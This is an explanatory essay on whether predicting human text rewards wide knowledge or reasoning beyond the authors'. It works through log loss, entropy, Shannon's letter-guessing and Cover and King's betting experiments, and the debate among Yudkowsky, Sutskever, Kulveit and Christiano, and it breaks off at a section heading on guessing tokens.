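# Does predicting human text reward wide knowledge or deep reasoning?

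## What the question is and how prediction is scored

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. In pretraining, its developers adjust the numbers inside it, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the text that actually came next in an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Base models can summarise, translate and solve some mathematics problems, although they were trained only to predict the next piece of text. People disagree about how far such training can go. A model can predict better by knowing what many experts know, and also by reasoning further than the person who wrote the text. If low prediction error comes mostly from wide knowledge, pretraining should produce systems that know more than any person but reason no better than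 the people they learned from. If it requires reasoning beyond the authors' own, pretraining on human text could produce systems that reason better than those people.

A short passage contains both kinds of difficulty. Suppose a student on a chemistry forum asks for the pH, the measure of acidity, of a mixture of 100 millilitres of 0.20-molar acetic acid and 50 millilitres of 0.10-molar sodium hydroxide. A chemist replies:

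> Acetic acid has a pKa of 4.76. The hydroxide turns 5 mmol of the acid into acetate and leaves 15 mmol, so the pH is 4.28.

The pKa is a constant that measures how strong an acid is. A reader has to remember that acetic acid's is 4.76, because thinking harder about the question will not supply it. The 4.28 has to be calculated by adding the logarithm of the ratio of acetate to leftover acid to the pKa: 4.76 + log₁₀(5/15) = 4.28. This also takes some memory, since the reader has to know the formula, but the reader must still be able to do the arithmetic.

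### Log loss and perplexity

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (Real systems often split a number such as 4.28 into several tokens, but here each number counts as one.) In next-token prediction, the model divides a total probability of 1 among all the tokens in its vocabulary at each position, and its score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability, measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and 10 bits for 1/1,024. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1 and infinite for a probability of 0, so a good predictor gives every token at least some probability.

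Researchers report the average log loss over many tokens, sometimes as perplexity, which is 2 raised to that average in bits. An average of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same as assigning equal probability to eight options. Many papers use natural logarithms and measure loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Both in training and in scoring, the model has the true text up to that point in view, whatever it guessed earlier. A predictor that failed on 4.76 therefore has the right figure in front of it when 4.28 comes up. Take two imaginary predictors, one with a large memory and no arithmetic, the other with good arithmetic and a poor memory:

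| Next token | Large memory, no arithmetic | Good arithmetic, poor memory |
|---|---|---|
| 4.76 | probability 1/2, cost 1 bit | probability 1/32, cost 5 bits |
| 4.28 | probability 1/32, cost 5 bits | probability 1/2, cost 1 bit |
| Average | 3 bits, perplexity 8 | 3 bits, perplexity 8 |

Their scores are identical, and from the average alone nobody could work out which skill earned it.

### Entropy and the predictor's own shortfall

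No predictor gets its average score down to zero, because writers have choices. Suppose that half of all chemists writing the sentence above would print 4.76, a quarter 4.75 and a quarter 4.74. A predictor that gave exactly those probabilities would score 1 bit half the time and 2 bits the other half, for an average of 1.5 bits, which is the lowest possible. Someone with a vague memory, who spread probability evenly over eight values including these three, would score 3 bits every time. A predictor that put 98% on 4.76 and 1% on each of the other two would average about 3.3 bits, worse than the person with the vague memory, because it was overconfident.

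The 1.5 bits that even the best predictor pays are the entropy of the text at that point. Whatever a predictor pays on top is its own shortfall. The split is exact: if *p* is the true probability of each possible next token *w*, and *q* is the probability the predictor gives it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(w)}\right] \;=\; \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{1}{p(w)} \;+\; \sum_w p(w)\log_2\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

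The left side is the expected log loss, and the two sums on the right are the entropy and the shortfall. Technical papers call the shortfall Kullback-Leibler divergence or excess entropy. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that, in coding theory, it is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a text with a scheme designed for the wrong probabilities.

Claude Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), defined the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits (bits) per letter that the most efficient encoding would need. He had a person guess a passage one letter at a time and supplied the right letter after each miss. The guesser got 89 of 129 characters right. The misses clustered at the starts of words and syllables, where a sentence can still go several ways. After the first three letters of "reading", the guesser got the rest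 of that word and all of the next, "lamp", without an error. Estimated entropy falls as the predictor sees more text. Shannon put it at 4.14 bits per letter for someone who knows only letter frequencies, 3.56 with one preceding letter in view, and roughly 1 with a hundred. He said that structure running over paragraphs and chapters might lower it further.

Entropy does not depend on how much computation a prediction takes, and much of the dispute is about this. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a list on the internet of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Suppose one entry is 8,633, 89, 97, with the smaller factor always first. The product determines the factors, so the entropy at "89" is zero. A predictor that cannot factor and guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes loses about 4.4 bits there, all of it shortfall, while the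 person who made the list only had to multiply. If the primes had several hundred digits, the entropy would still be zero, but no one knows how to build a predictor that could avoid the loss. The shortfall therefore does not distinguish between facts the predictor lacks, calculations any chemist could do, and computations no one can feasibly do.

Nobody can tell from a text alone how much of a model's loss on it is entropy and how much is the model's shortfall. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a classic sentence about city councilmen who refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. Language models of about 2016 were split evenly between the two groups, so their loss was one bit, all of it shortfall. Their loss would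 be the same if the sentence were truly ambiguous, so it takes a human to establish that it has only one sensible reading.

Researchers can only estimate the entropy. One way is to use the lowest loss that any available model reaches as an upper bound. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) does this and gets about 0.71 bits per byte, a byte being roughly one character of English. For a different sample, recent web pages, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, assume an entropy of about 0.46 bits per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48. They call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. For example, the largest model they tested from Delphi, an openly available family, has 9.7 billion parameters and a loss of 0.64 bits per byte. That loss is 0.16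 bits above the entropy if the entropy is at the top of their range, and 0.27 bits above it if the entropy is at the bottom.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth here means that one predictor has the knowledge and habits of many authors. The 4.76 is a very small piece of it. A large body of text also contains Ottoman tax law, the function names of obscure programming libraries, and chemists who write "mmol" beside others who write "millimoles". Each author would predict some pages well and most badly.

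Depth means how long and difficult a chain of inference a predictor can carry out. The chemist's answer took a few short steps: find the amounts of acid and hydroxide, subtract, divide, take a logarithm, add. How much of this the predictor must do depends on how much the author wrote out. If "5 mmol" and "15 mmol" are already on the page, only the last steps remain. If the chemist had given only the final figure, the predictor would have had to do every step. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses a starker case, a transcript in which a physics professor considers a student's question in silence and then answers. The transcript contains none of that silent reasoning, so to predict a novel answer accurately, a predictor has to reason about physics at least as well as the professor did.

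This requires reasoning at most as deep as the author's own. Any good predictor needs some of that depth, but how much is a matter of degree, since a predictor that only recognises the topic will still guess many of the professor's words. Authors may also spend hours on a paragraph, cross things out and consult notes, which readers don't see in the finished text. The model, as Yudkowsky points out, has to produce its probabilities for each token in a fixed number of internal steps.

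The dispute is about whether predicting text rewards reasoning deeper than the author's own. Such reasoning can help wherever something is easier to record than to predict. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* credits Yudkowsky and Soares with an example in which doctors record case histories of a new disease that they do not understand. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later runs a fever, which the doctor measures with a thermometer and writes down. Someone predicting the word "fever" from the earlier lines could get part of the way using the loose association between coughs and fevers, but would need something like a theory of the disease to do much better. Yudkowsky also gives the examples of results sections in scientific papers and news reports of a given day's events.

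In such a case, wide knowledge could supply what this author lacked if another doctor later worked out the disease and published the explanation, and the model trained on it. Some of what happened to the patient may also be chance, or may depend on facts missing from the earlier text. That part is entropy, and no reasoning will remove it. So a text being hard to predict doesn't prove that deeper reasoning would predict it better. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, had a different reason for thinking next-token prediction could surpass human performance. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that a network that had learned from ordinary people's text what makes them act as they do could extrapolate to an imaginary person of far greater ability.

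### Three questions in one

Much of the argument goes wrong because people confuse what a perfect predictor would need, what would lower the loss next, and what a given model has learned.

A flawless predictor has no shortfall. It would factor the enormous products in Yudkowsky's list and would surpass any human. Few people dispute this, and it settles little. In the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter saw no reason to think that present architectures, with any realistic size and amount of data, could come near perfect prediction. Another observed that perfectly predicting what one's own retina will register next is just as hard, so by this standard the human brain's task has no ceiling either. Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to compare perfect performance on the two tasks. He was answering people who held that training on human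 text cannot make a system smarter than the text, because imitation would never require it.

His reply shifts the question to which improvements would next lower the loss of a model as it stands today, and by how much. Arora and Goyal use a formula that other researchers fitted to one family of models, called Chinchilla. It gives the loss as a constant, which they read as the entropy of the text, plus two terms that shrink as the parameters and the training text grow. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the constant is 2.32 bits per token and the other two terms add 0.36 bits. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would halve those 0.36 bits but lower the total loss by less than 7%. The constant is an extrapolation and applies only to that family's design and way of splitting text into tokens, but it shows the rough scale of the possible improvement, which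 is a fraction of a bit per token, gained by whatever means is easiest.

The score is an average over tokens, so how often a kind of token appears matters a great deal. If one token in a hundred depends on a fact the model lacks, and knowing the fact would save 2 bits each time, learning these facts would lower the average by 0.02 bits. If one token in a hundred thousand requires deeper inference than its author's, and managing it would save 10 bits, the average would fall by 0.0001 bits, two hundred times less. These frequencies are invented, and the real ones would have to be measured. The gain from deeper inference is still above zero, and defenders of Yudkowsky's post in the LessWrong discussion relied on this to argue that the incentive to improve does not stop at human level. Their argument does not show whether that incentive is strong enough to shape a model of finite size.

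Training may fail to find an improvement that would lower the loss. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Nagarajan and Bachmann, 2024) argues that for certain classes of task, the usual training procedure, which always shows the model the true preceding text, can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. A model trained on next tokens can also contain more than statistics about tokens. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published in Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers at Anthropic examined how one of the company's Claude models predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it tracks its position in the line along curves that wind through a six-dimensional space, and compares quantities by rotating those curves. Nobody could have deduced that mechanism from the definition of log loss, so finding out what a particular model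 can do requires testing it or examining its internal workings.

Today's leading systems complicate testing because they are not base models. According to If Anyone Builds It, GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 were trained only in prediction. Developers now train their models further after pretraining, typically with methods that include reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and its developers adjust it towards the attempts that earn a reward. When such a system proves a theorem, the proof alone doesn't show whether the ability came from prediction or from the later training.

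## What each answer claims and what it forecasts

The rival answers took their present form in a few weeks of spring 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. On 15 March, the day after the release, Sutskever spoke with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, and Alan Thompson published a transcript as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). Sutskever said that the training after pretraining communicates to a network how it should behave but teaches it no new knowledge. If so, almost everything a model could do came from prediction, and people argued about how capable prediction could make it.

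### A ceiling set by the authors

In its simplest form, the ceiling view holds that even a flawless language model would write like people, because it learns to write like the internet and people wrote the internet. AGI Friday still called this a common argument in 2026. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had heard it from skilled engineers at Google, who thought that a network of any size could not exceed human intelligence because the internet is human-level. They conceded when the commenter mentioned text that no feasible computation could predict, such as the input that produced a cryptographic hash.

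Another commenter there, titotal, offered a version that such examples don't rebut. In this thought experiment, developers train a far more advanced GPT on every chess game people have played, excluding games by computers and by players who cheated with one. The model is still scored on predicting the next move, so when Magnus Carlsen is about to make a mistake, the best prediction is that mistake. Titotal granted that predicting Carlsen would take a brilliant understanding of chess, but expected the model to lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win, because the model would be learning how people play.

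Tom Shlomi objected that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If a page names the winner above the list of moves, a good enough predictor will use that information to predict the moves. Anyone who wants strong play can write "White wins" above a game with no moves yet. Titotal answered that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

Some invented numbers show what each of them has right. Suppose that in a certain position one very deep move always wins, that people find it once in a thousand games, and that White wins half the time after any other move. Among the games White won, the deep move has a share of

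$$\frac{0.001 \times 1}{0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5} \approx 0.002$$

The "White wins" label doubles the move's share, but a model that plays what winners played will still almost never find it. If the opponent were so strong that any other move won only once in ten thousand games, the 0.5 in the calculation would become 0.0001 and the share would rise to about 91%. A perfect predictor given the label would then usually play the deep move. But White would win only about one in 900 such games, and a collection of human games would contain few of these wins, so training would hardly ever correct a model that got the 91% wrong.

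Some people claim only that progress gets harder near human level. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (20 April 2023) argues that language models face weaker pressure to surpass human abilities than systems that learn open-ended tasks by reinforcement learning, and counts this as a reason to think them relatively safe. A related argument is that human language is a compressed record of what people have observed and worked out, so a model can learn their picture of the world from text without repeating that work. To go further, it would have to learn from its own experience of the world, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned by playing against itself. For most subjects, that is far slower than reading. People who make this argument expect a soft ceiling, with progress slowing as a model runs out of things that people have recorded.

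### Predicting what someone else wrote

Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to the idea that the model's job is to imitate. A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to assign probability to what that particular writer put down. He imagines someone who is asked to make up words and says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". A mind that had heard the first three words, and perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted online, might give "mongo" a probability of 20% and lose only 2.3 bits. Yudkowsky did not think GPT-4 was near this level. He argued that such a mind could play the speaker convincingly while being cleverer than the speaker, just as an actress can foresee someone's mistakes and act them out without being prone to them herself.

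Yudkowsky also compared prediction with the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. He thought producing a sample that passes for real was much easier than predicting the particular thing that came next. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that continuing a given text in a way that looks human is even harder than next-token prediction. One reason to believe him is that a predictor is given the true text after every wrong guess, while a producer has to continue from its own mistakes.

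Much of this concerns how well a predictor knows the author. Two of Yudkowsky's other examples bear more directly on reasoning.

In the results section of a scientific paper, the writer knows things the reader doesn't. A researcher who reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by nine points got that figure from an instrument, and it appears nowhere earlier in the paper. A predictor with a rough idea of such drugs might spread its probability evenly over 16 values and lose 4 bits. Another, with a correct theory of how the drug works, might narrow the range to 4 values and lose 2 bits. The remaining 2 bits are entropy, because they depend on which patients happened to enrol. The 2 bits that the second predictor saves are a reward for understanding the drug, possibly better than the researcher did.

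A predictor that had read forty trials of similar drugs might save the same 2 bits without any theory. A later article in its training text might also give the answer, as with the bat farmer's disease. An information gap therefore rewards deeper reasoning only for the part of the gap that wide reading cannot close.

The other example is the time gap between writers who revise for hours or days and a model with a fixed number of steps per token. Yudkowsky loosely put that number at 200 for GPT-4. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before, and then has to give its probabilities. It can reuse results it computed for earlier tokens, but it cannot spend more steps on a hard one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write, but Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people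 also improvise rap battles. A better example is a mathematician who spends an afternoon looking for the right substitution in an integral and then writes it down in one line.

To predict that line, a model would have to do an afternoon's search in one pass through its layers. No person can do that, so the time gap does reward superhuman speed, but only in reaching a conclusion the author also reached. A model of limited size may well fail, incur a high loss on that one line, and then easily predict the rest of the solution with the substitution in view. The one-pass limit also matters less when a model generates text, because it can write out intermediate steps and read them back. Sutskever told Patel that the models of the time were bad at multistep reasoning when they had to do it silently, and quite good when allowed to think out loud.

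### What a limited predictor would learn

Kulveit posted a long reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* the day after it appeared, and his objection to rap battles was a small part of it. He agreed that the task has no ceiling in the limit, but thought we can infer very little from this about what a system will learn. Similarly, working out what kind of mind could predict lottery numbers doesn't teach us much about the people who try.

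Kulveit argued that brains and GPTs both have limited resources and have to allocate them where they reduce prediction error the most. Modelling a stranger closely enough to expect "mongo" would take an absurd amount of data and computation to save a few bits on a nonsense word. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. A predictor can do nothing about the random ones, but the simplest way to predict the systematic ones is often to reproduce the process that produced the error. A limited predictor will therefore tend to do roughly what the author did wherever that is the easiest way to predict the author.

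Limited resources can still produce substantial results, though. The commenter Kulveit compared the GPTs' task with predicting one's own retina, and Astral Codex Ten drew a similar parallel with the brain in 2026. A friend of Kulveit's worked on the Large Hadron Collider data that led to the discovery of the Higgs boson. This required a human brain to model the combined output of a vast number of particle collisions, as recorded by a complicated set of detectors and computers.

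In a follow-up, Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman", because its task was to model the written output of all humanity. He compared it with Amazon's recommendation system, which chooses products for a hundred million customers better than one person could, although a person might well do better for a single customer they knew closely. He thought humanity as a whole would probably predict text much better than GPT-4 if everyone on Earth studied one other person and read everything that person wrote. He also thought that GPT-4 needed more examples than people do to learn a pattern. He was unsure whether training had produced its cleverer methods independently, because they help to predict human text, or whether the model had picked them up because human text already reflects them. He expected a mixture.

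Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting the idea of a human ceiling. Kulveit accepted the post's conclusion but still held that one step in the post did not support it. Yudkowsky had called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the GPTs' task is harder than being an actual human. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion took this to mean that the task leaves room to do better than people do, and added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

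On that reading he is right, and the ceiling view in its plainest form is wrong. But this settles little, as Christiano illustrated with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A program that learned the game and won a third of the time would do no better than chance, and the difficulty of perfect play would be of little interest.

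Christiano asked instead whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write, or *by* predicting it. One test is to have a model predict how a news story will turn out, and then have it predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the same question. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from having learned to repeat useful steps that people wrote down. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. Predicting the outcome directly draws on unspoken knowledge about news stories that no person has, while imitating human steps seemed to him more useful for most economically relevant work. He agreed that a model close to perfect prediction would have almost no need to copy anyone's steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model got that close, so the question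 would remain empirical for the models that matter.

dxu and habryka, in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, reached a similarly uneven forecast. Habryka is Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He strongly expected that a model trained on human text would develop many vastly superhuman abilities, such as memory for facts, skill at predicting the next token and speed at writing code. But people have learned from long stretches of feedback to steer around the traps that would take them off course. The model only imitates the result, so if something throws it off a task, it will go wrong in the same way every time.

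### Text as a projection of the world

Yudkowsky supported his case with a remark he credited to Sutskever, that predicting text means predicting the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever said "projection" instead of "shadow", and NVIDIA's report of the event, *AI Opener* (2023), quotes him the same way. He said that to compress the statistics of text really well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced the text, and that the more accurately it predicts the next word, the higher the resolution of that representation.

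As evidence he mentioned an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. Nobody had trained the network to judge this, but knowing it helps a great deal in guessing what a reviewer will write next. So prediction can recover a hidden cause of the text. But any human reader would spot this cause too, so the neuron is no evidence that prediction recovers causes human readers miss.

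Sutskever's better-known example is a detective novel. On the last page the detective names the culprit, and the network has to predict that name. The novelist presumably chose the culprit early and arranged the clues to fit, so writing the name takes no deduction, while predicting it may take a lot. This is Yudkowsky's asymmetry between writing and predicting, although attentive human readers also solve such puzzles. With ten equally likely suspects, a correct deduction reduces the loss by only 3.3 bits, once in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Huang asked whether networks learn to reason in this way. Sutskever replied that their reasoning was not yet as good as some of their other abilities and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go. He thought ordinary progress was fairly likely to improve their reasoning.

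### The imaginary person

Sutskever's remark to Patel about an imaginary person of far greater ability goes further, because no such person has written any text to predict. He suggested asking the network what someone with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. When Patel wondered where the network would get that insight, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people, because predicting that data well requires working out their thoughts, feelings and ideas. He thought the extrapolation would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

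The main difficulty is that nothing in pretraining corrects a bad portrayal of a genius if the training text contains only what novelists have geniuses say. The network may produce that instead of what a genius would think.

Astral Codex Ten retells a story from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. A user asked a GPT model a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a smart one. The first time, the model was continuing a text that contained the question, and most such texts do not continue with a brilliant reply. The story makes it plausible that a good description of the speaker can bring out the best of what a model has already learned. It does not show whether a description can bring out anything better.

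How far the extrapolation can go probably depends on which quality it extends. Some people make fewer mistakes than others, have read more, or can keep track of more details at once, and it is fairly clear what it would mean for a model to go further in the same direction. Removing individual mistakes, as a majority vote among authors would, might make a model better than every one of them. But having more of what ordinary people have does not obviously lead to an idea that nobody has had, and Patel's question about where the insight would come from is hardest to answer there.

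### Conclusions implicit in the record

Another argument that a network could go beyond the people who wrote its training text is that text carries information about the world. "Dogs are mammals" is a more common sentence than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so a network that models text also models, imperfectly, the things the text is about. Much of the written record consists of measurements, log files, databases and reports of experiments, which usually differ in form from fiction and opinion. Taken together, these records support conclusions that none of their authors drew. This argument doesn't depend on an imaginary genius or on any single token being hard to predict.

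Suppose nutritionists have found that a certain food lowers the level of some protein in the blood. Specialists in joint disease, who do not read the nutrition journals, have found that a painful condition gets worse when that protein is high. Nobody has written that the food might help with the condition. A model that has learned both literatures could infer this in one short step. In cases like this, wide knowledge is almost all a model needs to reach a conclusion that no author reached.

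Sutskever told Huang that networks trained only on text could tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He thought that information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, so things that are hard to learn from a few billion words become easier with trillions.

It is less clear that prediction rewards drawing the new conclusion, that the food might help. If nobody has written this down, the network never has to predict it in training, so any reward must be indirect. Later text may depend on the conclusion without stating it, as when case reports describe patients who changed their diet and felt better. A network may also save space by storing one general rule instead of the many facts that follow from it, and the rule may cover cases that no one has examined. This saving matters most when the network is short of space, and a network with parameters to spare could store the facts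 and never find the rule. Even a network that holds both findings about the protein may never connect them unless someone asks the right question.

The written record also limits what can be learned by predicting text. People know how to do many things they have never written down, and what they have written may be consistent with several accounts of how the world works. Darwin inferred from the deep nectar tube of an orchid that there must be a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the bottom, and naturalists later found one. But no one could have derived the full description of a new species of bacterium from papers written before anyone had collected it. Nobody knows what share of future findings is already implicit in existing text.

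### What the answers lead one to expect

None of these writers gave a full list of predictions, but their arguments imply some that researchers could check. All of the answers are compatible with a model that has a better memory than any person, so superhuman recall does not favor any of them. They make different predictions about how well the model reasons and how well it anticipates findings that no one had written about when it was trained. Researchers could test the latter by pretraining a model only on text from before a certain year and comparing the accuracy of its predictions of later results with that of experts. A reviewer in the LessWrong discussion said the question of pure prediction was academic by 2024 because developers were already adding other kinds of training, but base models can still help to answer it.

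| What to observe | Imitation has a ceiling | A limited predictor buys what is cheap | The record holds unstated conclusions | Prediction rewards out-reasoning the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where gains appear as loss falls | In knowledge, style and ordinary reasoning, slowing as the model approaches its authors' level | Mostly in knowledge and common patterns; in reasoning where it is frequent and takes few steps | Increasingly in questions that join facts from separate fields | Also in text that defeats expert readers, such as unpublished results |
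| Can it exceed the best contributor in a field? | In breadth across fields, but not at the field's hardest work | In recall and speed; in long reasoning, mainly by reusing steps that people wrote out | Yes, where the missing piece lies in another field's literature | Yes, in reasoning as well, if the model is large enough and training finds the improvement |
| Does it draw new conclusions? | Rarely, and none beyond what its authors could have drawn | Some, mostly by short inference | Many, from findings already in print | Yes, including theories that no author had |
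| How much does it need training other than prediction? | It cannot pass human level without it | A good deal, for long and reliable chains of reasoning | Some, to make it look for connections and check them | None in principle, though other training may be quicker |

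## Comparing a model with one reader and with a group of readers

The simplest way to test whether a low loss requires deep reasoning is to have people do the model's prediction task on similar text. If people who reason better than the model still have a higher loss, the model must be making up the difference in some other way, most likely through wide knowledge. Scoring people is hard, though, because no one can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word.

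### Guessing letters

Shannon used text without punctuation or lower case, so his reader chose among only the 26 letters and the space. In the version of the game that produced his estimate, the reader guessed each character until getting it right, and Shannon recorded only the number of guesses. In one 102-character passage, the reader got 79 characters on the first guess and needed more than five guesses for only eight.

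These counts contain all the information in the passage. Shannon imagined giving them to an identical twin of the reader, who would make the same guesses in the same order and could therefore recover the text. So the entropy of the text cannot be higher than the entropy of the counts. It can be lower, because the counts do not show how uncertain each character was. Suppose a reader gets 80% of the characters on the first guess and 20% on the second. If every character was an 80–20 choice, the entropy is 0.72 bits per character. If 60% of the characters were certain and the other 40% were toss-ups between two letters, half of which the reader got right first time, the entropy is 0.4 bits per character.

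Shannon showed that the true figure lies between these two extremes. If $q_i$ is the share of characters that the reader finds on the $i$-th guess, the entropy per character, $F$, satisfies

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; \sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{1}{q_i}$$

Shannon proved the lower limit on entropy only for a perfect guesser, though he concluded from rough calculations that it also holds for human guessers. For the main experiment he took 100 passages from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. When the reader had seen the preceding 100 letters, the first guess at the next one was right 80 times out of 100, which gave a lower limit of 0.6 bits per character and an upper limit of 1.3.

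The 1.3 figure is the one to compare with a model's loss. A predictor would score 1.3 if it used the reader's ranking of the letters and gave each rank its own probability, the same at every position. The reader therefore has to judge which letters are more likely, but not estimate their probabilities. Shannon also made the task easier by letting the reader consult frequency tables and a dictionary, and by using ordinary literary English, on which people generally scored better than on newspapers, scientific work or poetry.

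He also had the reader guess backwards from the end of a passage. The reader found this much harder but still guessed 66 of 101 characters correctly on the first try, compared with 70 going forwards. The entropy is the same in both directions, and the score is evidently a poor measure of the reader's effort.

One reader is weak evidence about people in general. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated his game with 683 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service for small paid online tasks. The participants predicted 172,954 characters in 225 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their first guesses were right less than 20% of the time at the start of a sentence and nearly 80% of the time after a hundred characters, much like those of Shannon's reader.

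Ren and colleagues' final estimate of 1.22 bits per character comes from the best 1,000 sessions, while all the sessions together gave about 1.4. Selecting sessions made sense because entropy concerns the best possible prediction, so bored or distracted players shouldn't raise the estimate. But they selected by the number of guesses, so the best sessions probably include more than their share of easy sentences and lucky guesses. The 1.22 is best read as an estimate for good players when they do well. The 1.4 covers all players, including any who weren't native English speakers and any who searched for the sentence online, which the researchers could not prevent.

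Their data also cast some doubt on Shannon's figure. When they drew random samples of 100 sessions, the estimates averaged 1.34 and mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47. With samples of 1,000, the average was 1.41. A small sample tends to miss the rare, surprising characters that raise the estimate most, so Shannon's hundred passages could easily have given too low a figure.

### Betting on letters

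A count of guesses doesn't show how sure the reader was. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, therefore replaced the guesses with bets. A player starts with one unit and, before seeing each character, divides all their money among the 27 possibilities. The stake on the right character pays 27 for 1, and the player loses the rest. Someone who puts half their money on the right character ends the round with 13.5 times as much, while someone who spreads it evenly ends with what they had.

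If $b_t$ is the fraction of the money that the player staked on the character that came up in round $t$, then after $n$ rounds the player has $S_n = (27b_1)(27b_2)\cdots(27b_n)$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{b_t} \;=\; \log_2 27 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

The left side is the average log loss of a predictor whose probabilities are the player's stakes, so the winnings can be converted into bits. A player who always spreads the money evenly breaks even and has a log loss of log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. One who averages 1.3 bits over 75 characters turns one unit of money into roughly 10⁷⁸ units. A player who puts nothing on the character that comes up goes bankrupt and has an infinite log loss.

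Twelve people played this game on up to 75 characters of the same Jefferson biography. Kontoyiannis (1996), in *The Complexity and Entropy of Literary Styles*, and Ren and colleagues both give individual scores of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two more players, who bet on a longer passage from a popular psychology book, scored 1.26 and 1.30. *Evaluating the Human Language Model* gives a narrower range for individuals, 1.3 to 1.7.

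Cover and King also pooled the players' bets into a single committee bet. Debowski (2018) gives the committee's score as 1.25 bits per character, and *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the same figure for the whole experiment. If the best individual on that passage scored 1.29, the committee beat every one of its members. The difference of 0.04 bits per character adds up to 3 bits over 75 characters, so the committee would finish with eight times as much money as its best player. The loss fell because the players knew or noticed different things, not because any of them reasoned further. A model trained on the writing of millions of people can similarly draw on what different people knew or noticed.

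The experiment had only twelve people and a few dozen characters, so its evidence is suggestive and can't show how much a much larger pool would gain. Kontoyiannis puts the combined estimates at 1.25 to 1.35, and at the upper end of that range the best player would have beaten the pool. Whoever the players are, pooled bets can never score worse than the members do on average.

The estimates also depend a lot on the passage. Kontoyiannis estimated the entropy of five 75-character passages of Jane Austen, using a program that looks for repeated strings in more than two million characters of text. His estimates ranged from 1.25 to 1.84 bits. In a 1998 experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, eight people guessed letters in extracts from four books, and their scores ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits. A difference of 0.1 bits between a person on one text and a machine on another therefore means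 very little.

In the 1990s, though, people seemed well ahead of models. A model of three-word sequences, built from more than 500 million words, scored 1.75 bits, partly because it had to predict all 96 printable characters. Teahan and Cleary's best figure was about 1.46 bits. Kontoyiannis thought people did better because they follow a text over hundreds of pages and understand it. Someone who reads "The Bible" at the start of a book can be fairly sure that it won't later turn to differential geometry. He quoted Cover's view that a computer able to compress text as well as the best human should count as understanding it. He also asked how many bits understanding is worth, and whether machines would overtake people anyway as their memory and speed improved.

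In 2019, Ren and colleagues cited a neural language model, Transformer-XL, that scored 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text written with the same 27 characters. This was lower than even the best human sessions, although the model had several hundred characters of context and the human estimate used only 70.

### Guessing tokens

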